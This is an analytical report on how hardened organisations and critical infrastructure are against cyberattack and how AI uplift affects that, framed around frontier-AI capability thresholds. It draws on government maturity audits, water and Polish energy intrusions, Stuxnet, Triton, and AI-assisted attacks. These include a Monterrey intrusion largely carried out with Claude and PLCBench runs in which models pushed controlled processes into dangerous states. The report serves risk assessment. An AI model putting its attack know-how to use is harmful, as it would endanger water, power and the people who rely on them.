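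The audit covered only one department, so it can't show how common this is, but it does show exactly how a self-assessment can go wrong. Assessors also find more than a questionnaire would. In a joint assessment of an important government body in July 2023, ASD made 20 critical findings and suggested 90 further improvements.

Full maturity assessments take a lot of resources. ASD carried out only seven in 2024–25, and at that rate it would need about 27 years to visit every federal body once. It also chose high-priority organisations, so the results would not represent the whole government. If assessors concentrate on places where they expect trouble, their findings will make the average organisation look worse than it is. Assessors who check only a sample of machines can also miss a vulnerable one that an attacker finds.

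#### Scanning from outside

ASD also scans the internet-facing parts of government networks. These scans do not depend on honest reporting, and ASD can repeat them quickly when a new flaw appears. It did so in 2023 for CitrixBleed, a flaw in remote-access software that let attackers take over sessions without a password or second proof of identity.

The results depend heavily on what ASD counts. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the share of government email domains with effective protection against forged senders rose from 65% to 85%. The share of government bodies that protected at least 90% of their domains rose only from 49% to 52%, because a few bodies with many domains produced most of the first increase. The measured share of servers with effective website encryption fell from 35% to 32%, mostly because ASD had become better at finding badly configured servers.

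An external scan doesn't show whether staff reuse passwords, whether an intruder could move freely inside the network, or whether anyone would respond to an alarm. An organisation with well-maintained internet-facing systems can therefore look like a harder target than it is. A scan can also make an organisation look like an easier target than it is, because an old server running a vulnerable software version may hold no data and have no connection to other systems.

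#### Counting incidents and insurance claims

Incident counts are the only one of these measures that involves real attackers, but they leave out intrusions that organisations don't notice or don't report. In 2025 only 35% of Australian government bodies said they reported at least half their incidents to ASD. Some of the unreported incidents were probably too minor to need reporting. ASD warned government bodies of possible malicious activity 223 times that year.

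Federal bodies accounted for 33% of the incidents ASD responded to in 2024–25, but they also report more than any other sector, so this share doesn't show that they were the softest targets in Australia. Similarly, 74% of large businesses in the British survey said in 2025 that they had identified a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 43% of all businesses. Large firms attract more attacks, but they also have more people watching for them. Low incident numbers can therefore result from either good defences or a lack of monitoring.

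Differing definitions also make incident counts hard to compare. ASD received 348 reports from federal bodies in 2022–23, of which only 52 concerned confirmed incidents. A year later it compared the 348 reports with 406 incidents it had responded to, so the apparent growth may partly reflect a change in what it counted. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Security* (2026) reports that ASD responded to more than 1,500 incidents across the country in 2025–26, but without the number of attempted attacks, we can't tell whether defences had weakened or attackers had become more active.

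Insurers can measure the damage in money, which the other methods cannot do. But they see only firms that bought a policy, and many of the least defended firms may never apply or may fail the insurer's security questions. Claims also omit losses too small to be worth claiming. Insurance records therefore probably make the whole population look better defended than it is, although firms that expect to be attacked may be more likely to buy cover.

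### Why an average hides the soft targets

UpGuard, which sells security ratings, scanned the 200 largest companies on the Australian stock exchange (UpGuard, 2026). They scored an average of 728.5 out of 950, a B on UpGuard's scale. Scores varied widely by sector, from 673 for mining and other materials companies to 776 for information technology companies. UpGuard was also highly confident that passwords from one company in ten were circulating in data collected by infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords from infected computers. An attacker who gets one of those passwords may be able to log in to a company's systems even if the company has an excellent score.

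ASD's figures show a similar division. Adding up the 2025 results for the eight controls gives an average of 4.4 controls at Level Two per government body. But 22% of bodies had reached Level Two on all eight, so the others averaged only 3.4. Good practice is clearly concentrated in the same bodies, because fewer than 1% would have met all eight if success on one control had nothing to do with success on another.

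Suppose 5% of a million firms are soft targets. An attacker who will take any victim and tries 1,000 of these 50,000 firms a month would need more than four years to get through them. Making the other 950,000 firms twice as hard to breach would raise the national average hardness considerably but hardly affect this attacker.

The formula from the first section can compare two imaginary countries with the same average hardness. In one, every organisation has a hardness of 3. In the other, half have a hardness of 0 and half 6. As before, AI raises the attacker's skill from 2 to 4.

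| Expected victims | All at hardness 3 | Half at 0, half at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts spread across the country, without AI | 27 | 45 |
| 100 attempts spread across the country, with AI | 73 | 55 |
| 10 attempts on the softest targets, without AI | 2.7 | 8.8 |
| 10 attempts on the softest targets, with AI | 7.3 | 9.8 |

Without AI, the divided country has more victims in both cases. An attacker who can find the soft half, for example by searching for exposed login pages, succeeds almost every time. With AI, the uniform country has more victims from widespread attacks, because its middling defences are no longer good enough, while half of the divided country remains fairly safe. An average doesn't show how many organisations are soft or how many are in the middle, where AI adds the most victims per attempt.

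### How many organisations are "reasonably hardened"

OpenAI's High threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets" but does not specify how many organisations qualify. If the phrase meant Level Two on all eight controls under the current rules, 22% of Australian federal bodies would have qualified in 2025. That figure probably overstates how many meet the standard, since it relies on self-assessment and compensating controls, but it may understate how many could resist a Level Two attacker, because a body that fails only on macros might still keep most intruders out.

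The share of organisations that count as "reasonably hardened" depends heavily on the definition. Requiring only multi-factor authentication at Level Two would raise it to 34%, and requiring only timely patching of operating systems would raise it to 62%. Neither would be a sensible definition on its own, but a developer who used the phrase could have meant a group of almost any size.

The Australian percentages also do not apply to private companies. Federal bodies must follow security rules, and ASD helps them do so, while a small business may have no security staff. The British survey suggests that many firms lack even basic protections, but its questions do not match ASD's levels, so it gives no equivalent percentage.

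Active defence is another gap. In 2025, 90% of Australian federal bodies had a plan for responding to incidents. In 2023, 82% had one, but only 69% of those bodies practised it at least every two years. A written plan is weak evidence that someone would stop an intruder at night or on a weekend. Attackers may also become faster than the controls were designed to handle. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* describes official advice from 2026 that AI is cutting the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use from days to hours. If so, a body that meets the 48-hour deadline could still be too late.

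ASD already does some of the testing needed to connect maturity with hardness. In its Active Vulnerability Assessments, staff imitate a sophisticated attacker inside an important organisation's network over a long period and try to stay undetected. If ASD published how long its teams took to reach their objectives at each maturity level, and how often the defenders caught them, without naming the organisations, a developer could say how hard a Level Two organisation is to attack. The sample would have to include ordinary organisations as well as important ones.

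## Water and power operators that are critical but poorly defended

Water and energy supplies can be poorly defended even though governments call them critical. In attacks on American water utilities since 2023 and on Polish energy sites in December 2025, the attackers often needed little more than a device they could reach and its default password.

### The intrusion at Aliquippa

In November 2023 intruders took over a controller at a station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, that pumps water to two townships. The device was a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs pumps and opens valves. They put an anti-Israel message on its screen because the Israeli company Unitronics had made the controller. Hammer recounts in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that staff took the controller offline and ran the station by hand.

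WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security warnings, linked the case to similar intrusions in several states. *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors*, a joint advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, blames a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The attackers did not need an exploit or a stolen login, because the controllers were open to the internet and probably still had Unitronics' default password, which iTnews' *US water facilities under attack, cyber agency warns* gives as "1111".

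In 2023 CISA did not know whether the attackers had done more than change the screens, though their access would have allowed it. A later joint advisory, the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), reports that the attackers compromised at least 75 devices and replaced control programs with malicious code, which investigators were still finding in 2026.

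On 12 December 2023, about three weeks after the attacks began, Unitronics released software that requires customers to change the default password, but it protects only those who install it.

### The scan of American drinking-water systems

In October 2024 the inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which oversees drinking water in the United States, scanned the larger utilities for weaknesses. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) covers 1,062 systems that each serve at least 50,000 people. The scan was passive, meaning it examined what each system exposed to the internet without trying to break in.

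MeriTalk reports that 97 systems had critical or high-risk vulnerabilities, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that another 211 had less serious ones. The last row of the table is the total minus both groups.

| Worst weakness found | Systems | People served | Average per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-risk | 97 | 26.6 million | 274,000 |
| Medium or low-risk | 211 | Almost 83 million | About 390,000 |
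| Neither | 754 | About 83 million | About 110,000 |

The first group makes up 9% of the systems but serves 14% of the people. Utilities with known weaknesses are on average much larger than the rest. This may be because large utilities have worse security, but more likely it is because they have more equipment on the internet for a scan to find.

The results do not show that an attacker could cut off water to 26.6 million people, because the inspector general included weaknesses that would only let someone steal customers' data, and a passive scan cannot tell whether a faulty server is connected to the pumps. The scan also left out nearly all the small utilities. Hammer, citing the EPA, puts the number of community water systems at about 50,000, so the inspector general looked at roughly 2% of them. When EPA staff inspected systems directly, more than 70% were violating basic security requirements,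 for example by keeping default passwords or sharing one login among all staff. Those systems may not be typical either, but the figure suggests that Aliquippa was not unusually careless.

### The attacks on water controllers in 2026

In April 2026, the FBI and six other American agencies published an advisory, updated in July, about an Iranian-affiliated group that had been disrupting controllers in water, energy and local government since at least March. The attackers rented servers, installed the manufacturers' own programming software on them and connected to badly configured controllers over the internet, much as a technician might. They then copied and altered the control programs.

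Some of the changes did much more than display a message on a screen. At one victim, the altered program kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that held it within safe limits. The attackers also disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so a system could become unsafe without warning to its operators.

A larger wave followed in late July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported attacks on more than 30 water systems in Minnesota and incidents in at least six other states. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) lists loss of pressure and flooding among the effects, and warns that untreated groundwater can seep into pipes when pressure falls. *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in July,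 though not all were disrupted. Báo Mới's *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ*, citing a CSIS study, reports that a pumping station failed in Clayton County, Georgia, and residents had to boil their water.

The press suspected Iran, but in early August the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) noted that the federal government had not officially confirmed who was responsible.

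Despite the publicity, 791 controllers of one of the affected models were still accessible online on 17 November, according to a study by the security company Securin described in TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security*.

### The attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, describes the aim as purely destructive and compares the attacks to arson. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* mentions a formal attribution to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026.

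Every wind and solar site had a FortiGate firewall with its remote login page open to the internet and no multi-factor authentication. The low-skilled attacker in the FortiGate campaign, which began two weeks later, looked for the same weakness. CERT Polska could not establish how the attackers got into the wind and solar sites, because the firewalls' logs had been erased by those attackers. Some of the firewalls had run with known flaws for long periods. Operators in the industry also often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen login could have given access to many of them.

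Once inside, the attackers damaged the equipment that connects each site to the company running the local grid.

| Equipment | Missing protection | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hitachi remote-control units | Default login; no check that new firmware was genuine | Corrupted firmware made them restart endlessly |
| Mikronika remote-control units | Default login with full privileges | The attackers deleted the system files |
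| Protection relays, in two cases | Default file-transfer account still active | Shut down and would not restart |
| Operators' display computers | Default administrator password | Malware destroyed their data |
| Devices that link serial equipment to the network | Default login | Reset, with a new password and an unreachable address |

The display computers provide a rough natural experiment. Where the administrator password had been changed from the default, the attackers tried to guess it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. That change was enough to protect the computer from attackers who could coordinate a campaign against 30 sites.

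The sites kept generating electricity because the damage cut only their communications and remote control. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well. It adds that Poland's power system would have remained stable at the time even if all 30 sites had stopped.

#### The large heat and power plant

Between March and July 2025, someone was inside the large plant's network, looking for industrial control systems and stealing login details. CERT Polska thinks this was probably the same attacker who returned in late 2025, but could not confirm it. The late 2025 attacker logged in through accounts without two-factor authentication, took over privileged accounts and prepared to send data-destroying malware to computers across the network.

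Antivirus software did not recognise the malware. A second program, which monitored each machine's behaviour, had placed bait files that triggered an alert when anything began to change them. This program stopped the malware on more than 100 machines and blocked another version later the same day. The attackers still overwrote data on at least one server by starting it from a different operating system. The plant was easy to enter and its staff failed to remove an intruder for months, but its machines were fairly hard to wipe.

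#### The smaller plant

CERT Polska revealed another attack in August 2026. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains how the attackers reached a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

The attackers started at a wind farm, where they moved from the firewall to a mobile router. The router was on a private mobile data network, separate from the internet, that the grid company used to communicate with energy sites. A configuration mistake let any device on this network contact any other. The attackers scanned the network and found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password. From there they entered the plant's operational technology and studied it for about a week. On 29 December they stopped and locked the controllers for a steam turbine and a water treatment system.

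The plant's own firewall resisted two rounds of login attempts, but the attackers were already behind it. A test of that firewall would have made the plant look much harder to attack than it was.

Maintenance work was under way, so the plant blamed a contractor's mistake. Its operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. No customer lost heat or electricity.

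In July the American agencies had recommended private mobile networks as one way to protect controllers connected by modem. CERT Polska found that the mistake that enabled the Polish attack was common in Poland, and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises operators to block contact between devices on these networks and to trust them no more than the internet. A utility that followed the American advice without these precautions might have been easier to attack than it appeared.

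### Why these operators stay soft

Money is part of the explanation, since small local governments run most American water systems and have little to spend on security. After the July attacks, the American Water Works Association asked Congress for help, arguing that utilities had long needed support for investment in security (AWWA 2026). But several of the missing protections, such as a changed password, cost almost nothing. Small utilities often have nobody whose job is to check for them.

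Industrial equipment also stays in service much longer than office computers, often for decades, because a utility has little reason to replace a pump controller that works. Products from different periods and suppliers accumulate, and no one person may understand them all. Securin found no fix for 42% of the flaws it examined in water equipment. In Poland, three of the four firmware versions on the damaged Hitachi units were too old to check whether an update was genuine. The fourth could, but nobody had switched the check on.

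Contractors need remote access because a small operator cannot keep a specialist at every site. Controllers exposed to the internet often connect through mobile modems that contractors installed, sometimes without proper documentation, so a utility may not know its controller is online. One contractor may also set up many customers the same way. The FBI warned in July that this could let attackers "multiply successes". The MOVEit flaw gave Cl0p a similar advantage.

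Operators' legal duties on security are weak or incomplete. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) reports growing support for stricter oversight and calls for minimum standards. In 2024 the EPA had no incident reporting system of its own. Detailed rules can also leave gaps if they protect only the organisation that wrote them. In Poland, grid companies required energy sites to send them data over a serial link, which made the grid companies harder to attack. A wind farm complied, but no rule covered its router's administration page, and the attackers got in through the router.

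Safety concerns also slow patching. Restarting a controller may stop a pump or a turbine, and a faulty update could make equipment behave dangerously. The American advisory tells operators to assess the risks before changing anything and to patch during planned downtime, though it allows faster action on flaws that attackers already exploit. An operator who can shut down only once a year cannot meet a 48-hour deadline like the one in the Essential Eight. However, slow patching explains fewer of these intrusions than the other causes do, because a default password usually still works on a patched device.

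### Whether physical safeguards limit the harm

An operator could reply that none of these attacks was a disaster. Aliquippa's staff ran the station by hand, and the Polish plants kept supplying heat. After the July attacks, *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reported that officials had no evidence of unsafe drinking water. An attacker can copy or destroy files in seconds, but pumps and turbines have mechanical limits, and people nearby can usually switch them off.

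This is a fair description of what has happened so far, but it depends on conditions that an attacker can change.

Safeguards help most when nobody can change them remotely. Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks remote changes to the program, and the American agencies advise operators to use it after checking that the program is genuine. Shutdown and alarm functions in software offer less protection, and the attackers disabled them. In Poland they also disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them, leaving the substation without that protection until someone replaced the relays.

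The number of available staff limits how many sites can be run by hand. If a region has 20 technicians and each pumping station needs four of them to run by hand around the clock, they can keep five stations running. Customers may notice nothing if one station is disabled, but if attackers disable 30 stations, 25 will have nobody to run them. These numbers are invented, but in Minnesota more than 30 systems lost control of equipment within two days. Polish substations are normally unstaffed, so restoring them meant sending people out.

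Because the sites are small, a single intrusion can do only limited damage. But an attacker who exploits the same weakness at many sites can cause small failures that add up. Losing all 30 Polish sites would not have destabilised the grid, but CERT Polska limits that conclusion to the period in question, and it does not cover an attack on several hundred sites. A small site can also be a route to a more important one, as the wind farm was. Not all soft targets are small, either. The 97 American water systems with the worst weaknesses serve an average of 274,000 people each.

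The large Polish plant is the weakest case for the reply, because security software stopped the malware there, rather than a mechanical safeguard or manual operation. A Polish minister said the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. His claim is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's finding about the grid, and the figure matches the number of people who depend on the plant for heat. CERT Polska does not say whether wiping the plant's computers would have interrupted the heating, so outsiders cannot tell how close the attack came to doing so.

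The reply is a good reason not to treat every open controller as a potential catastrophe, but it doesn't justify ignoring soft targets, especially where attackers can reach many at once or where a failure in winter would be dangerous within hours.

### The gap in "hardened real-world critical systems"

OpenAI's exploit condition for a Critical rating applies to "hardened real-world critical systems", so a target must be both hardened and critical. A model that could disable thousands of water controllers that still have default passwords, but nothing better protected, would not meet the condition, however many people lost their water. The operation condition also requires hardened targets.

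| | Soft | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| **More critical** | Aliquippa's pumping station, for two townships; the smaller Polish heat plant; large American water systems whose weaknesses reach the pumps | The large Polish heat plant, but only against an attacker trying to wipe its computers |
| **Less critical** | A single Polish wind or solar farm; a Polish manufacturer attacked on the same day | None of these cases; a games company with excellent security would belong here |

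Only the plant in the top right cell could fall within OpenAI's phrase, and it allowed remote logins without multi-factor authentication. An isolated industrial plant would fit the phrase better. The wind and solar farms belong to a critical sector, but losing all 30 would have done little harm to the electricity supply. A threshold that covered every company in a "critical" sector would be too broad, but also requiring hardness would exclude most of the cases in which the public was at risk.

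The omission is defensible if the threshold is meant to measure only how capable a model is. Iranian and Russian attackers broke into these systems with ordinary tools and did not need a model, so a model that can do the same is not necessarily advanced. CERT Polska did find that a language model had probably written one piece of code in the malware used against the manufacturer. That code overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file.

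Access alone doesn't let an attacker do serious damage, however. Anyone who knows the default password can put a message on a controller's screen, but to make a pump exceed its safe limits while it appears to run normally, an attacker has to understand the control program and the machinery behind it. The same system can therefore be a soft target for the first attack and a much harder one for the second. AI could give substantial uplift with the second by explaining an unfamiliar control program or adapting one attack to equipment from several manufacturers. A test that measures only whether a model can break hardened software would miss this ability, which could let someone attacking a water utility cause a flood or contaminate the supply rather than just cause a nuisance.

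## Natanz and the difficulty of air-gapped industrial systems

An industrial plant with no outside connection is among the hardest targets for a cyberattack. The best documented attack on one is Stuxnet, malicious software that sabotaged uranium enrichment at Natanz in Iran in the late 2000s. The plant's centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope used in reactors and bombs, were underground and on a network separate from the internet. The press has long attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted responsibility.

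### How Stuxnet reached the centrifuges

Most of what the public knows about Stuxnet comes from two investigations. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) is the security company Symantec's analysis of the software. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner, explains what the software did to the machinery.

People carried Stuxnet across the air gap, probably without knowing it. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the earliest known version was in development as early as November 2005. That version spread only through infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers, so somebody had to bring such a file into the plant and open it. Later versions could also spread from USB sticks and across local networks.

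The attackers did not have to infect the plant directly. Stuxnet logged the computers it passed through, and *Symantec dossier updated v14* (Control System Security, 2011) explains how Symantec used logs from about 3,000 machines to find where each chain of infection began. *Symatec Report Shows Stuxnet Worm Targeted 5 Iranian Facilites* (McCaney, 2011) reports that 12,000 infections led back to five organisations in Iran, which the attackers targeted between June 2009 and May 2010. Researchers believe these were companies whose staff or products could carry Stuxnet into Natanz. Yahoo News reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped get an earlier version inside, but no government has confirmed this.

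Later versions of Stuxnet used four zero-days. One let it run as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected USB stick. Its developers also signed parts of the code with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows treated those parts as the companies' own software.

Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, but almost none of those infections caused physical damage. It attacked only Siemens controllers set up exactly like those at Natanz. One type of controller there managed the valves and pressure sensors for up to six cascades, groups of 164 connected centrifuges. The early version of Stuxnet closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges. The later version spun the rotors too fast and then, weeks afterwards, slowed them almost to a standstill. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) calls the valve attack stealthier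 than the rotor speed attack and about ten times more complex.

In both cases the operators saw nothing unusual. During the valve attack, Stuxnet fed the controller's own program a recording of normal sensor readings (Langner, 2011), so the controller's safety logic was not triggered and its displays looked normal. Stuxnet also hid its changes from engineers who inspected the controller's code.

Estimates of the damage vary. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) inferred from inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, a little over a tenth of those installed. Centrifuges of this type often broke anyway, so Stuxnet may not have destroyed all of them. Iran's president admitted only to problems with a limited number. American officials told The New York Times in 2012 that the programme had lost 18 months to two years,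 but some analysts think the delay was much shorter, because Iran was soon enriching more uranium than before.

### Where the hardness came from, and what AI does to it

Langner argues that an attack like the one on Natanz has three layers: ordinary computers, industrial controllers and the physical process (summarised in Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program*). An attacker has to master all three. AI helps much more with some of this work than with the rest.

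#### Writing the software

Finding zero-days is the part of an operation like Stuxnet that AI has most clearly made easier. Stuxnet's makers needed four at a time when they were scarce. GPT-6 Cyber has since helped find hundreds in the Linux kernel alone.

AI models are less familiar with industrial controllers. In September 2026 the security company Forescout described an experiment in which a researcher used Claude to adapt a known exploit from one controller to a similar model by the same manufacturer. Claude had neither the source code nor a way to look inside the device while it ran. The last stage took eight and a half hours and $536 of AI usage, and the researcher had to steer Claude away from dead ends throughout. Forescout concedes that the same person might have finished sooner without AI. But once the exploit worked, Claude wrote two payloads for it in 12 minutes.

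In 2013, Langner wrote that once experts had packaged such exploits into easy-to-use tools, the skill needed to use them would "drop dramatically" (quoted in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds*). An AI model that adapts exploits on request would lower the skill needed in much the same way.

#### Getting across the gap

In a 2021 study covering 15 years of attacks, the Slovak security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to carry data in or out. ESET found no real attack that used the exotic methods researchers have demonstrated in laboratories, such as sending data by sound or radio waves. Most of the malware was for spying, which is easier than sabotage in one respect, because the drive only has to come back out with some files on it.

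AI cannot carry a drive into a building, but it could help an attacker deceive the person who does. Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulated attack described in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, does not test whether a model can get somebody to carry a drive in. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that in late 2024 and early 2025 a group known as KAMACITE held long email conversations with engineers and suppliers in the European control-system industry, using the industry's vocabulary. Language models are good at this kind of writing, and with them one operator could keep up many such conversations at once.

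Many attackers will not need a drive, because plants are often less isolated than their owners believe. Sean McGurk, then a senior cyber official at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in 2011 that his colleagues had assessed hundreds of private companies and never found an industrial network fully separated from the office network. On average, they found 11 direct connections between the two. That figure is 15 years old, and nobody seems to publish a regular count of plants wrongly described as isolated.

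Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems. Q2 2026* (2026) reports that Kaspersky's software blocked threats from the internet on 7.61% of industrial computers in the second quarter of 2026, and threats from removable media on 0.24%. The computers that met internet threats evidently had some route to the internet, although their owners may never have claimed they were air-gapped. Isolated computers probably send Kaspersky less data, so the figures may understate the importance of removable media.

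Imperfect separation still helps. The training organisation SANS notes that the same intrusions were slower and easier to detect on properly divided industrial networks than on networks with no internal barriers.

#### Knowledge of the process

As with the water controllers, an attacker who can send commands still needs to know which ones will do damage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) compares two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration changed valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the cooling system's compressors. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants, contained a mistake that made it delete itself, and the part that should have opened valves only added text to a file. Its makers apparently did not understand water treatment well enough, or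 never finished the program.

The most specialised example is fast16, sabotage software whose main parts date from 2005. It altered the results of engineering simulations rather than interfering with machinery. Very few people could have designed it, because one of its triggers responded only to densities that uranium or plutonium reaches when compressed in a nuclear weapon.

Attackers without such knowledge have to steal it. Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (2011) reports that Duqu, a spying program found that year, collected design documents that could help with later attacks on industrial sites. In 2025 several state-linked groups were copying configuration and alarm files from industrial networks to learn how the plants worked.

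AI can read a thousand pages of stolen manuals much faster than a person and explain them to someone with no engineering training. It probably already removes much of the difficulty with common equipment such as pumps and boilers. It helps less when important facts were never written down or when the only copies are on the isolated network.

#### A replica to test on

The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested Stuxnet on centrifuges of the same type at its Dimona nuclear site. If so, the attackers had to obtain and run machines that almost nobody can buy. AI doesn't provide centrifuges, as in the CSIS example in the first section. It can help an attacker build a simulation, which may be enough for a water tank whose behaviour follows textbook equations. But a simulation of a fragile machine with an improvised protection system, like Iran's, can only be as accurate as the measurements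 used to build it.

Forescout's experiment also shows why attackers need spare hardware. When the researchers asked Claude to turn the exploit into a tool for lasting remote control, one attempt wrote to the wrong part of memory and permanently broke the controller. An attacker who made that mistake inside a plant, rather than on a spare device, might be discovered before the attack had begun.

#### Feedback from inside

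Stuxnet's makers could not monitor it inside the isolated network and correct mistakes as they went, so they had to anticipate the plant's behaviour and write their responses into the code.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much feedback matters to AI attackers. The researchers connected real controllers from four manufacturers to simulated processes, such as heating a liquid or filling linked tanks. Five AI models each had network access to a controller, a description of the process and live readings from it, but no information about how the controller stored its data. They had to push the process into a dangerous state and hold it there for 30 seconds. The table shows how many of the 240 runs reached each stage.

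| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's service on the network | 191 |
| Read valid data from it | 142 |
| Changed any value | 141 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the dangerous state for 30 seconds | 75 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in between 5 and 15. Results also varied widely by make of controller. All 60 runs against a Siemens S7-300, from a family that Stuxnet also attacked, got as far as reading data, compared with 12 of 60 against a Mitsubishi controller. The researchers caution that the makes differed in several ways, so the communication protocol may not be the only reason for the gap.

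In a separate comparison, 64% of the runs that had changed a relevant value went on to achieve the objective when the models had more detailed readings from the process, compared with 44% when they had less detail. An attacker targeting an isolated network gets no live readings. A cloud-based AI model would also be cut off, so the attacker would have to send in a model small enough to run unnoticed on the plant's own computers, or go back to planning everything in advance.

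#### Independent safety systems

Industrial plants usually have a safety system that shuts down a dangerous process independently of the main controller. Natanz had a protection system that isolated failing centrifuges and relieved pressure, but it ran on the same controllers that the early version of Stuxnet took over. Stuxnet played back recorded normal readings, which hid the attack from both the protection system and the operators.

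The 2017 Triton attack targeted the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which was supposed to be separate from the rest of the plant's network. The intruders moved through the network to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and from there they loaded their own code onto the controllers. A physical key on the controllers could have prevented this, but someone had left it in the position that allows programming. A mistake by the attackers then caused the controllers to fail an internal check and shut the plant down safely, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. The United States later blamed a Russian government research institute.

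The attackers needed no USB stick because they could reach the safety system from the network. But they had to learn its manufacturer's unpublished proprietary protocol, and AI would speed up that kind of work. The flaw in Forescout's AI experiment was one it had used in earlier research, in a scenario where an attacker overrode a movable bridge's safety system. AI can therefore help attack safety systems that are software on a shared network. It cannot affect a spring-loaded relief valve, but it can help an attacker find a way to cause damage without triggering the valve.

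A Swedish minister said that built-in protection had defeated an attack on a thermal power plant in spring 2025, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026). The protection may have been a safety system or ordinary computer security.

#### A lasting physical effect

Reloading a program from a backup can take minutes, but replacing broken machinery can take weeks. Many attacks on industrial systems therefore cause no serious harm, even when the intruder controls the equipment. The successful runs by Zhou and colleagues held a process in a dangerous state for 30 seconds, which might burst a pipe in one plant and have no effect in another.

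Even Stuxnet's effect was limited. Langner believes its makers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually, so that Iran would blame poor manufacturing. This prolonged the attack but let Iran replace machines as they failed. The Israeli food producer's loss was temporary, though rebuilding its refrigeration system took most of a week. AI can suggest which parts of a machine are slow to replace, but it can't change how much stress those parts withstand.

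### How far AI-assisted intruders got in 2026

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, as part of a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files the attacker left behind, most of them scripts written by AI. Claude did most of the technical work, and an OpenAI model analysed the stolen data.

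The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment until Claude, while mapping the office network, found a server linking that network to the control systems. Without being told what the server was, Claude recognised its software, identified it as a valuable target and found that a single password protected it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got into the control systems.

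Help Net Security goes too far in arguing that Claude supplied "exactly the ingredient" whose scarcity had kept such attacks rare. By its own account, that ingredient is knowing how to break the machinery, and Claude only pointed out where the machinery might be. Claude still contributed by identifying the server within hours of gaining access to the network, because the attacker might otherwise have missed it or taken much longer to find it.

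*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) describes a second case. Attackers were using AI to write scripts that posed as ordinary monitoring tools while reading and changing data on Siemens controllers. The agencies believe the attackers were studying their targets and practising for later disruption. These attackers got further than the Monterrey attacker because they reached controllers, but those controllers were exposed to the internet or poorly separated from it. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI notes that the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

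The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools. Dragos finds that current models offer attackers no new capabilities specific to control systems. Both can be true, because an attacker can use AI to write scripts for well-known weaknesses much faster without learning how to damage a plant.

No AI-assisted intruder is publicly known to have crossed an air gap, or to have broken machinery after getting in through an office network, but some attempts may have gone unnoticed. After a break-in at an American utility in May 2025, investigators could not tell whether the intruders had moved towards the control systems, because nobody was monitoring the networks in between.

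### Whether AI will erode this hardness

#### The case that it will

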